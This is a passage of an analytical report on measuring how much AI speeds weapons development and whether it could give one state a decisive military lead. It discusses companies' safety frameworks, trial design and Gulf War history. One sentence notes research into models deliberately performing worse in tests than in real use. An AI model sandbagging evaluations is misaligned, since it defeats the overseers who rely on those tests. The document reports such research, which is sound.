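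The drone war also gives some support to Huntington's view that arms races in quality lead to parity. Each side has gained an edge several times and lost it within months, because the other could capture the new device, study it and build its own. But rapid copying has not ended the war, and copying may be harder when one side can keep its weapons hidden.

### Targets in Britain and NATO

Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 sets targets of signing contracts within two years for major equipment, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology that the forces can use quickly. The same month, NATO's leaders endorsed a plan under which member states should generally adopt new technologies within 24 months.

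The British targets cover only the time until officials sign a contract, and most development of a large weapon happens after that. NATO's target applies to products that already exist or nearly do, so a member could meet it by buying a finished drone without developing anything faster. Both plans draw heavily on Ukraine's experience, and neither depends on AI to speed up design.

### What speed tells a rival

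A government may want faster weapons development to deter an attack, catch up with a stronger rival or pull ahead of everyone. Hegseth gave the first and third reasons when he called speed "the decisive factor in maintaining deterrence and warfighting advantage", as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems* reported. His AI strategy leans towards advantage, with references to "dominance" and to updating AI systems faster than an enemy can adapt. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States wants a permanent lead, even if American officials see that lead as the best way to prevent a war.

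China's 2019 white paper suggests a state that is catching up. It said that the Chinese military "still lags far behind" the world's leading forces and warned of technological surprise. But the 2017 AI plan aims for first place, and China's forces have improved a great deal since 2019. The same computers, design tools and factories could help China catch up or take the lead, which is another case of the security dilemma. British and NATO leaders say they want to deter Russia, but Russian planners may doubt that too. Ukraine's motive is the clearest because it is defending itself against an invasion, though its long-range drones have also damaged bombers in Russia's nuclear forces.

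Rivals can learn more from what a state buys than from its slogans. From an order for 10,000 cruise missiles, they can infer something about which targets the state's generals have in mind and when they could attack them. They can infer neither from a promise to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth also put some of the Pentagon's AI projects in classified annexes. Faster development would make purchases less informative too. If a state needs ten years to replace a missile, its current arsenal is a fairly good guide to what it could use in a war next year, but if it can change its weapons every few months, rivals have to plan for weapons they have never seen.

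## Can we measure how much AI speeds weapons research?

Rivals planning for weapons they have never seen need some idea of how soon those weapons could arrive. No government has published a figure for how much AI speeds weapons development that separates its contribution from the effects of new factories, extra money or waived tests. Researchers do measure uplift, the gain in speed or success that people get from using an AI system, but mostly for amateurs who might misuse a chatbot, for programmers, and for the AI companies' own research.

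### What AI companies test for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish rules for testing whether their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time) have dangerous abilities. The rules set thresholds, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

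| Company | Areas with thresholds | Whose weapons work counts | Gain compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Novices at the lower threshold, experts at the upper one | For novices, the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, well-resourced teams | For novel weapons, a world with only the AI models of 2023 |
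| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

No company on this list has a threshold for missiles, aircraft or other conventional weapons, and none tests how much its models would help a state's weapons laboratory. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a subject for further research but sets no threshold for them. Its concern is help that would speed up a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", a description that poorly fits a programme a government announces at conferences.

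Anthropic comes closest to measuring how much AI speeds weapons research. It lists weapons development, along with energy, robotics and AI itself, among the fields where automated research could quickly upset the balance of power. However, it tests only AI research, because current models are probably strongest there and the results are easier to assess. That is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't measure the effect on weapons development.

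OpenAI's criteria help to explain the gap, because they suit a terrorist attack much better than a shift in power between states. The company tracks a danger only if, among other things, the same kind of actor could not have done the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. If AI helped a state build a new cruise missile in seven years instead of ten, the danger would probably not qualify, because the state could have built the missile anyway and its rivals would have years to respond.

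OpenAI may yet change its list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near the highest cyber threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that threshold. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still covers the same three areas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws in California and the European Union, adds nuclear threats and harmful manipulation but does not name conventional weapons.

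Government institutes test much the same things. Britain's AI Security Institute examines how models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and how well they can act on their own. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. In November 2024 the American institute, under its earlier name, set up a task force with the Pentagon and the Energy Department whose subjects included conventional military capabilities. The task force appears to have published no results on them.

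### Novices and national laboratories

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to attempt a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a great deal.

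Even a precise result from a trial with novices would not show how much AI speeds research at a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos. The trial measures whether AI makes success more likely, because novices may be unable to do the work at all. Scientists at a weapons laboratory already know how to build a warhead or a missile, so the useful measurement there is how many months AI saves.

Tests of public chatbots do not capture how much AI helps weapons experts, who could gain more or less than the tests suggest. AI might help experts less because they already know most of what it can tell them. But it might help them more because they can recognise a wrong answer, give the model classified test data and check its ideas on a supercomputer. A laboratory may also use a version of the model that does not refuse questions about weapons.

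Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is somewhat more relevant. A model crosses it if a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026 the company judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed this threshold. A nuclear weapons laboratory has billions of dollars and already employs its specialists, so access to one more is not its main constraint.

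### How the companies measure speed

The companies' measures of their own research are a better model for weapons because they measure speed. OpenAI would consider its highest threshold for self-improvement crossed if AI let it produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and if that pace lasted several months. A defence ministry could apply the same test to generations of missiles.

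Anthropic has considered more carefully what causes faster progress. It looks for progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the increase.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Researchers who each became twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Similarly, engineers who produced twice as many missile designs would not necessarily halve the time to a working missile.

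The measures of acceleration also change. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. The July version replaced that threshold. Companies have good reasons to improve their definitions, but a ministry that kept changing its baseline could not tell whether its programmes were speeding up.

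Google judges how much AI speeds up AI research partly from its own records, because it thinks no other group is likely to put much more effort into this research than Google does. This does not hold for weapons. A state laboratory will put far more effort into using a model for weapons research than the company that made it will, so the company's own tests could easily underestimate the gain.

### Randomised trials

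The cleanest method is a trial that randomly assigns some engineers to use AI and others to work without it. With enough engineers, the two groups should differ only in their use of AI, so any difference in their working times is probably due to it. The tasks would have to be unclassified stand-ins for weapons work, such as redesigning a bracket for a weather instrument or planning the tests of a small civilian engine.

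Finding enough engineers is harder than it sounds. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference AI makes to the logarithm of the working time, and σ measures how widely those logarithms vary between engineers. The two fixed numbers give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Suppose σ is 0.8, so that a fairly slow engineer takes about 2.2 times as long as a typical one. If AI halves the working time, δ is 0.693 and each group needs 21 people. If AI cuts it by a fifth, δ is 0.223 and each group needs about 200, for a total of about 400 missile engineers, which few countries could spare for an experiment.

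A study needs fewer people if each of them does several tasks, some with AI and some without. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, used this design with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own software projects. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but the tools have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date. In a later round, many programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. Weapons engineers who have come to rely on AI might do the same.

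Trials also tend to cover a few hours or weeks of work. They leave out the wait for a test range and the arguments about requirements, which take up much of a real development cycle.

### Scoring AI on timed tasks

Researchers can also time skilled people on a set of tasks and then see which tasks an AI system can do alone. METR's time horizon for a model is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This method takes less work than a trial because researchers can reuse the human times for every new model.

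In May 2026 METR considered its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, because its tasks were no longer hard enough to test the best models. Detailed design of the LRSO cruise missile, by comparison, took about 20 months. Tasks that long would be very expensive to time, and engineers would disagree about how to score the results.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. Pruet and colleagues note that models can do many tasks only when allowed enough reasoning, so a state willing to spend more might get much more out of the same model. OpenAI is also studying whether models might deliberately do worse in tests than in real use.

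The biggest weakness of these tests is that the AI works alone, whereas in practice engineers have to check its work. Suppose an AI takes one minute to do an analysis that would take an engineer ten hours, but the engineer then needs five hours to check it. The AI is 600 times faster than the engineer, but the job gets done only about twice as fast.

### Programme records

Governments already have records of when their programmes began, passed reviews and delivered, and the Pentagon has ordered monthly reports on cycle times for its leading AI projects. Unlike trials, these records cover the whole development cycle, including delays.

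Comparing project times before and after AI adoption can mislead because many things change at once. Suppose projects that adopt AI cut their average time from 24 months to 14, while similar projects without AI cut theirs from 24 to 18 because of new contracting rules. The first group saved ten months, but the second saved six without AI, so only four months can be credited to AI. Even this comparison fails if managers gave AI to their best teams or easiest projects. There are also few large programmes, and each takes so long that the AI models from its early years are obsolete before it delivers.

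More data is available for software, and it shows why the choice of measure matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before. The weapons equivalent of coding activity is the number of designs a team can generate, so a defence ministry that counted designs instead of working, certified weapons could greatly overestimate AI's effect on military power.

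He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers under an AI mandate and counted merged work, meaning changes that a team has accepted into its product. This is a stricter measure than activity because somebody has to approve each change, though an accepted change may still be of little use. A mandate also reduces the bias that arises when enthusiasts adopt a new tool first, but if everyone has to start on the same day, there is no comparison group.

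A weapons laboratory could get round this by giving AI to its teams in stages and drawing lots for the order. For a few months, it could fairly compare teams with and without AI on real classified work. The result would still be rough, because a laboratory has few teams and they talk to each other. But this is probably the best evidence a laboratory could collect without slowing its work much.

### Asking the people who do the work

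Surveys are quick and can cover work too secret for outside researchers to watch, but they are the least reliable measure of speed. In METR's 2025 trial, the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down. Weapons engineers might also overstate the gains because they know their superiors have publicly promised large ones. Surveys are better for finding out which tasks people use AI for and where they still have to wait.

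The AI companies' figures on their own research raise similar doubts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but the ratings were made by its own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", also by its own measurements. The rise at Anthropic is large enough that something has probably changed, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed, because models could lead a quarter of the work while the whole programme moved only slightly faster.

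### What would make Aires Tide evidence?

NNSA claims that it developed Aires Tide, its AI-designed test vehicle, seven times faster than usual, although Sandia's figures suggest it was nearly five times faster. To show how much of the speedup came from AI, NNSA would first need to publish its baseline, which should be the average development time of several recent vehicles of similar difficulty, chosen before the work began. It would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of the 3D printer that made the body, as the table illustrates. The table's figures of 24 months for traditional work and five months for Aires Tide come from Sandia, and the other two are invented.

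| | Traditional manufacturing | 3D printing |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24 months | 10 months |
| With AI | 20 months | 5 months |

With these numbers, AI makes development only 1.2 times faster under traditional manufacturing, because the team still has to wait for parts. Once the team has a printer, AI doubles the speed of development. Together they save 19 months. The printer alone would save 14 and AI alone four, and the team saves the remaining month only by using both. It would therefore be wrong to credit AI with the whole fivefold speedup, or to conclude that it hardly mattered.

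A single team with a printer but no AI could get different results from NNSA's team because of luck or skill, so the agency would need to repeat the comparison over several vehicles. Both teams would need the same budget, priority at the test range and standard for success. Otherwise, any difference might come from the extra attention that a showpiece project gets.

NNSA should also record how long each stage took, including specification, simulation, printing, the wait for a test range and analysis of the flight data. If AI cut three months from design but the vehicle then waited three months longer for a range, the total time would hide the gain. The record should include failed designs and repairs made after tests, because a quick design that needs more rework may save no time overall. Publishing the working hours and computing costs would show whether AI had saved effort or NNSA had gone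 faster by spending more.

These records would probably not need to reveal anything about a warhead, since Aires Tide carries no nuclear explosive. NNSA has already published the vehicle's length, drop height and printing time. It could presumably also publish how many weeks the design took.

### Who should hold the results?

Secrecy is harder to avoid for real weapons. From a detailed breakdown by stage, a rival could learn where American programmes are slow and which tasks benefit most from AI. If researchers also published the tasks, a rival could use them to train its own models. AI developers have the same problem with ordinary benchmarks, but the main harm there is a misleading score.

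Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacked if it thought a rival's new weapon was more than about 72 percent likely to arrive. A reliable study that lowered the state's estimate from 80 to 60 percent would have removed its reason to attack. But a study could also raise the estimate, and a government that published only reassuring results would soon lose its credibility.

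Part of the answer is for researchers to publish full results from trials on ordinary civilian engineering tasks, while withholding some of the tasks so that developers cannot train models on them. People with security clearances could examine the weapons records. An unclassified summary could then give a range, such as "between 10 and 30 percent less time in design", without naming the weapon.

None of the institutions that could do the measuring is ideal. AI companies know their models best, but they sell them to the laboratories and cannot see most of the classified work. The laboratories have the records but would be judging their own success. Google says it aims to share evaluation results with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but a government that wants faster weapons also has an interest in the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may be the best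 American candidate because it already audits secret programmes and has no weapons of its own to promote, though it would need more technical staff to run experiments.

Pruet and colleagues called in February 2026 for "careful large-scale studies" of how frontier reasoning models affect science and technology. They point out that governments based their security plans on the past pace of science. If AI does speed up science, those plans become more dangerous the longer governments wait for better evidence. They think AI companies can supply much of the technical knowledge for the studies, but they find no existing programme able to coordinate them. Because Pruet and colleagues work for OpenAI, outside researchers should choose what to measure before the results come in.

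They also propose tracking how much AI computing each country can sustain and how fast it could redirect that computing in an emergency. An intelligence agency could probably estimate these figures for a rival more easily than it could measure how fast the rival's engineers work. But computing power is only an input, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. A state with twice the computing power might therefore not get its missiles any sooner if its engineers still have to wait for a test range.

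## Could AI give one state a decisive military lead?

Some writers expect that, despite waits for test ranges and other delays, the state with the best AI will pull so far ahead that it could dictate terms to all other states. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better than anyone.

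One possible route is a superweapon, an invention that would give a state a decisive lead by itself. Mitre (2025) calls this a "wonder weapon" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The testimony drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, an American policy research organisation. His example is software so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. He asked senators to imagine an AI company that could produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers at the touch of a button.

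Mitre presented this as something AGI might make possible. In a talk that June, he said no such tool existed yet, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AI models such as OpenAI's Astra have since become much better at hacking, but breaking into many networks falls far short of disabling every unit that could retaliate.

In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage because it would speed up all military research at once. He thinks it plausible that, if AI rapidly improved itself, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition crushed Iraq's large army with very few losses of its own. *AGI as National Security*, an anonymous set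 of notes on his essay, puts the American technological lead in that war at 20 to 30 years. Lawfare, a website on law and security, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation" and compares a state that alone had it to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. That comparison exaggerates the role of technology, because tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox also helped the Spaniards.

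### What is a year's lead worth?

If AI makes research *k* times faster, a state that is *L* years ahead of a rival working at the same speed leads by *k* × *L* years of progress at the old pace. With research ten times faster, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress. (If the two states start level and the rival merely gets the same AI a year later, the gap is nine years, because the rival makes a year of ordinary progress while it waits.)

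| Research speed | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 1-year lead | 3-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 6 months | 14 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 times faster | 2.5 years | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 40 times faster | 10 years | 23 years | 40 years | 120 years |

The shorter leads are closer to current conditions. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and a broader estimate of about seven months. Research would have to run about 34 times faster to turn a seven-month lead into a 20-year one, the lower figure for the Gulf War.

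The multiplication is correct, but a lead in knowledge becomes a decisive military lead only if AI speeds up weapons research enormously and the lead lasts long enough for factories to produce the new weapons. The rival must also have no cheap way to counter them.

Nobody has measured anything close to a tenfold acceleration of weapons research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, although an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could bring it much sooner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first state to build superintelligence would need an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability to gain a decisive advantage, because other states would probably keep up with gradual progress.

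### Can factories keep up?

In the hypothetical ten-year programme, a weapon designed ten times faster still needs seven years of testing and production. If a rival runs the same programme one year behind, the ten-year gap in knowledge takes about seven years to become a gap between the two arsenals, and the rival can use that time to prepare.

Armed forces also replace their weapons gradually. Suppose two rival states each replace a tenth of their tanks every year, and one fields a new model a year before the other. Only a tenth of its tanks will be the new model when its rival's first ones arrive, and at that pace its lead stays at a tenth of its force. To re-equip completely before its rival has any new tanks, it would have to replace its whole force within that year.

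*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sceptical that AI could give one state a decisive military lead. It argues that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that robotics has advanced slowly compared with other AI. Even a brilliant design may therefore not lead to rapid mass production, at least in the short term.

Advocates answer that AI will eventually run the factories too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion" in which robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If robots could build more robot factories, the value of a head start would depend on how quickly the number of factories doubled. A one-year lead would give a state twice as many factories if the number doubled every year, but about 4,000 times as many if it doubled every month. Nothing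 made of steel and electronics has come close to doubling every month at that scale, and each new factory would still need machine tools, electricity and raw materials.

Software largely escapes this problem, so Mitre's cyberweapon is a more plausible candidate for a sudden advantage than a new aircraft would be.

### Would a lead grow or fade?

The most careful argument that AI could give one state a decisive lead starts with economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Tom Davidson presents as a tentative analysis, asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises its output further. A bigger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one.

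In Davidson's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two blocs neither trade nor learn from each other, and one produces 60 units a year and the other 40. By the time the larger bloc produces 600, the smaller produces 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller produces about 118, and the larger bloc's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 98 percent. If both had grown at the same rate, its share would have stayed at 60 percent.

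A leader that produces less than half of world output could not do this if everyone else traded with each other, because the others would form the larger bloc. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks its share could rise to about 70 percent if AI did for it what industrialisation did for Britain. It could also form a bloc with its allies, since it and they already produce more than half of world output. But he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, and he leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

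The leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading, and Davidson considers the difficulty of doing this the strongest objection. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American system might teach a German company to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replies that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets.

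Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, offers a way to tell a lead that lasts from one that fades. In this RAND model, two effects widen the gap between a leader and a follower: the leader learns from using AI, and better AI gets used more widely. Two others close it, because the follower copies the technology and the leader runs out of new uses. When hardware is plentiful and the technology does not simply accelerate by itself, the lead grows if

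β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is the extra use that better technology brings. One λ term is the yearly rate at which copying narrows the gap in technology, and the other is the yearly rate at which saturation narrows the gap in use.

Suppose that each year copying closes 15 percent of the technology gap and saturation closes 20 percent of the gap in use. The right side, the product of these two rates, is then 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.15, the left side, βρ, is 0.0225 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, the lead grows by less than 3 percent a year and takes about 26 years to double. If both are 0.5, it doubles roughly every two years. A self-reinforcing lead may therefore grow too slowly to matter in a military crisis.

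All these values are within the ranges Sytsma simulated, and no historical evidence narrows the ranges for β and ρ. In his simulations, some leads fade and others compound into extreme dominance. A shortage of computer hardware can slow the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader spends its profits on more hardware than the follower can afford. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour. It measures income, which a government would still have to turn into military power.

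### What won the Gulf War?

The Gulf War was one-sided. Coalition armoured forces advanced more than 250 miles in 100 hours. Shortly after the war, the US military estimated that Iraq had lost about 3,800 tanks, while American forces had lost 15 in combat. The historian Malkasian counts 240 coalition deaths, or about one soldier in 3,700, compared with between one in 50 and one in 20 in most earlier wars. Many people concluded that new technology had revolutionised warfare.

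Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, disputed this explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He argued that such low losses resulted from the interaction of technology and skill, and that neither alone could account for them. Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Some Republican Guard units piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed the tanks' positions and didn't stop American shells. They also failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. American crews with heat-sensing sights could exploit such mistakes from a distance, often before the Iraqis saw them.

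Biddle supported this with computer reconstructions of the tank battle of 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their main errors, even though the Americans kept their modern equipment. Losses also rose if the Iraqis repeated their errors but the Americans lacked some of their advanced technology. He also pointed out that US Marines with much older tanks suffered very few losses.

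Technology alone also doesn't explain the performance of Iraq's air force well. According to Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, the force was the sixth largest in the world, with about 915 aircraft, but it barely resisted. Some of those aircraft were Soviet MiG-29 fighters, a type that entered service only in 1983, so not all of Iraq's equipment can have been 20 to 30 years behind.

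If Biddle is right, the same technological lead would achieve much less against an enemy that hides, digs in and posts lookouts properly. His reconstructions depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and one battle can't represent the whole war. But Aschenbrenner's comparison depends on the stronger claim that technology would have produced a similar result against a competent opponent, and the Gulf War provides no evidence for that.

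AI might also supply the skill. Software that could fly drones or plan attacks expertly would not need years of training, and every copy would be equally good. Biddle's argument would then apply less to a side that had such software, though an opponent that found a weakness in one copy would have found it in all of them.

### Does new technology favour the attacker?

Even a weapon that nobody else has gives a decisive lead only if it helps a state overcome its rivals' defences. Scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the available technology. Jervis's theory of the security dilemma relies on this concept.

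Keir Lieber questions whether technology sets such a balance. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), he examined railways, modern firearms and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that they did not shape battles and leaders' decisions as the theory predicts. France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940, when Germany rapidly defeated France in a victory often credited to tanks. Germany used its tanks better and attacked where the French were weak.

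Lieber warns against predicting the outcome of a war from a weapon's design. His argument is less persuasive when applied to a superweapon, because the great powers soon all had most of the technologies he studied. A weapon that only one side has could affect a war quite differently.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI and international politics, found in 2019 that when both sides invest more in the same technology, the additional investment may help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, someone attacking software needs a flaw that the defender has not already found and repaired. When neither side searches much, the attacker finds few flaws. As both search harder, the attacker finds more, and many are still open. Eventually both find nearly everything, and the defender has closed almost all of the flaws the attacker knows about.

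Suppose a system contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds a share *p* of the flaws, the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 1 |

A leader in AI would gain the most if it searched for flaws much harder than its rival did. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If the attacker finds 90 percent of them and the defender finds 50 percent, 45 remain open to attack. If the defender also finds 90 percent, only nine do. Mitre's cyberweapon might therefore work for a while and then lose most of its value, even if the attacker's AI kept improving.

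The defender's advantage is incomplete even when both sides find most of the flaws. If each finds 99 percent of them, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one remains open, and a single flaw in the right place can be enough for an attack to succeed. Armed forces may also take months to install repairs, especially on old equipment. The same pattern may not hold for other weapons, because a defender can repair a software flaw more cheaply than it can protect a city from missiles.

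### Can numbers beat quality?

RAND's recent work on future warfare gives reasons to doubt that the side with the best individual weapons will win. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) considers how AI could affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyberattack and cyberdefence. It recommends that the US military, which has traditionally preferred smaller numbers of very advanced weapons, look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers, deception, freedom for local commanders and networks that can withstand attack.

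ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example from the report in which 950 simple drones defeat a force of better ones. The reasoning comes from the engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed during the First World War that, in some kinds of combat, a force's strength equals the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. If the better force had 500 drones, each twice as effective, its strength would be 2 × 500² = 500,000, compared with 950² = 902,500 for the simple drones. The simple drones would win with about 630 left. For an even fight, each of the 500 would have to be about 3.6 times as effective as a simple drone.

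Lanchester's law assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone, and it leaves out surprise and jamming, which can defeat a whole fleet at once. A leader in AI might also be able to build more drones as well as better ones. Still, because the law squares the number of drones but not their quality, a state with large factories could offset a considerable technical lead. Decoys can also be cheap, while the sensors they have to fool may have cost far more to develop.

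Scharre (2026), a military analyst, draws a similar conclusion from this year's war with Iran. The United States once had major leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but he doubts that it can have a comparable lead in drones and AI. Affordable drones and widely available AI are helping smaller states and armed groups fight stronger opponents. His argument is strongest for technologies already in use. A weapon developed with AI far more capable than today's might not spread so easily.

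### Is it better to invent first or adopt widely?

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that rising powers benefit more from spreading a technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in important new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries. American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put these methods to use. In the 1980s Japan led in several parts of the electronics industry, but the United States spread computers more widely and stayed ahead.

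Ding and Dafoe applied similar reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI with electricity. They think people pay too much attention to individual weapons, such as AI-guided hypersonic missiles, and too little to communications, logistics and manufacturing, and that most forecasts greatly underestimate how long AI will take to have substantial military effects. Pruet and colleagues agree that AI's greatest military effects will come through the foundations of national power, and cite the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors determine their longitude and so made navies more effective in distant waters.

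Mitre, too, testified that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. On this view, a lead of a few months in AI models gives little advantage if armed forces take years to put them to use. Grossman (2026) expects AI itself to spread widely and the advantage to come from data, the models that armed forces build from it and their ability to deploy those models.

Advocates of the decisive-lead view can reasonably answer that in Ding's cases, countries had to train engineers and persuade managers to reorganise their factories, which took human labour and time. If AI could do this work, a state could run as many capable copies as its computers allowed. The slow spread of electricity would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI would spread.

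This answer applies better to design than to the rest of the development cycle. Davidson, who takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, still expects AI to depend at first on human manual labour, existing factories and raw materials. Governments would also have to trust AI with decisions that officers and safety officials now make. If robots became as capable and plentiful as digital engineers, Ding's evidence would be much weaker. Until then, broad adoption will probably depend on existing factories and institutions.

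### An edge in one field

The United States won the Gulf War with few losses but did not get everything it wanted from Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A decisive lead would have to do far more than win one campaign, since it would also have to work against rivals better armed and better prepared than Iraq was.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would give a state a decisive lead over nuclear powers. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed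 peer.

Even Mitre's cyberweapon would not give a state a decisive lead on its own. As he describes it, the weapon would stop an enemy from retaliating with a cyberattack, but the enemy might still have its ships, missiles and soldiers. Mitre warns that it could upset the military balance in an important region, and a state might use those months to win a local war. To gain a decisive lead, the state would need similar advantages in other kinds of warfare before its rivals repaired their networks.

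## Does AI help copying and spying as much as invention?

A state that fields a new weapon is the only one to have it until a rival notices and copies it. AI may bring new weapons sooner, but it may also shorten this period of sole possession, because the rival's engineers and spies can use AI too.

Suppose the leading state fields a new weapon every six years, and its rival needs four years to notice and copy each one. The leader is then the only state with its newest weapon two-thirds of the time. If AI makes the leader three times faster, so that it fields a new weapon every two years, that share will depend on how much faster the rival becomes at noticing and copying.

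| Effect of AI | New weapon every | Rival needs | Leader is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 4 years | 67% of the time |
| Both sides 3 times faster | 2 years | 16 months | 67% of the time |
| Leader 3 times, rival 1.5 times faster | 2 years | 2.7 years | always |
| Leader 3 times, rival 6 times faster | 2 years | 8 months | 33% of the time |

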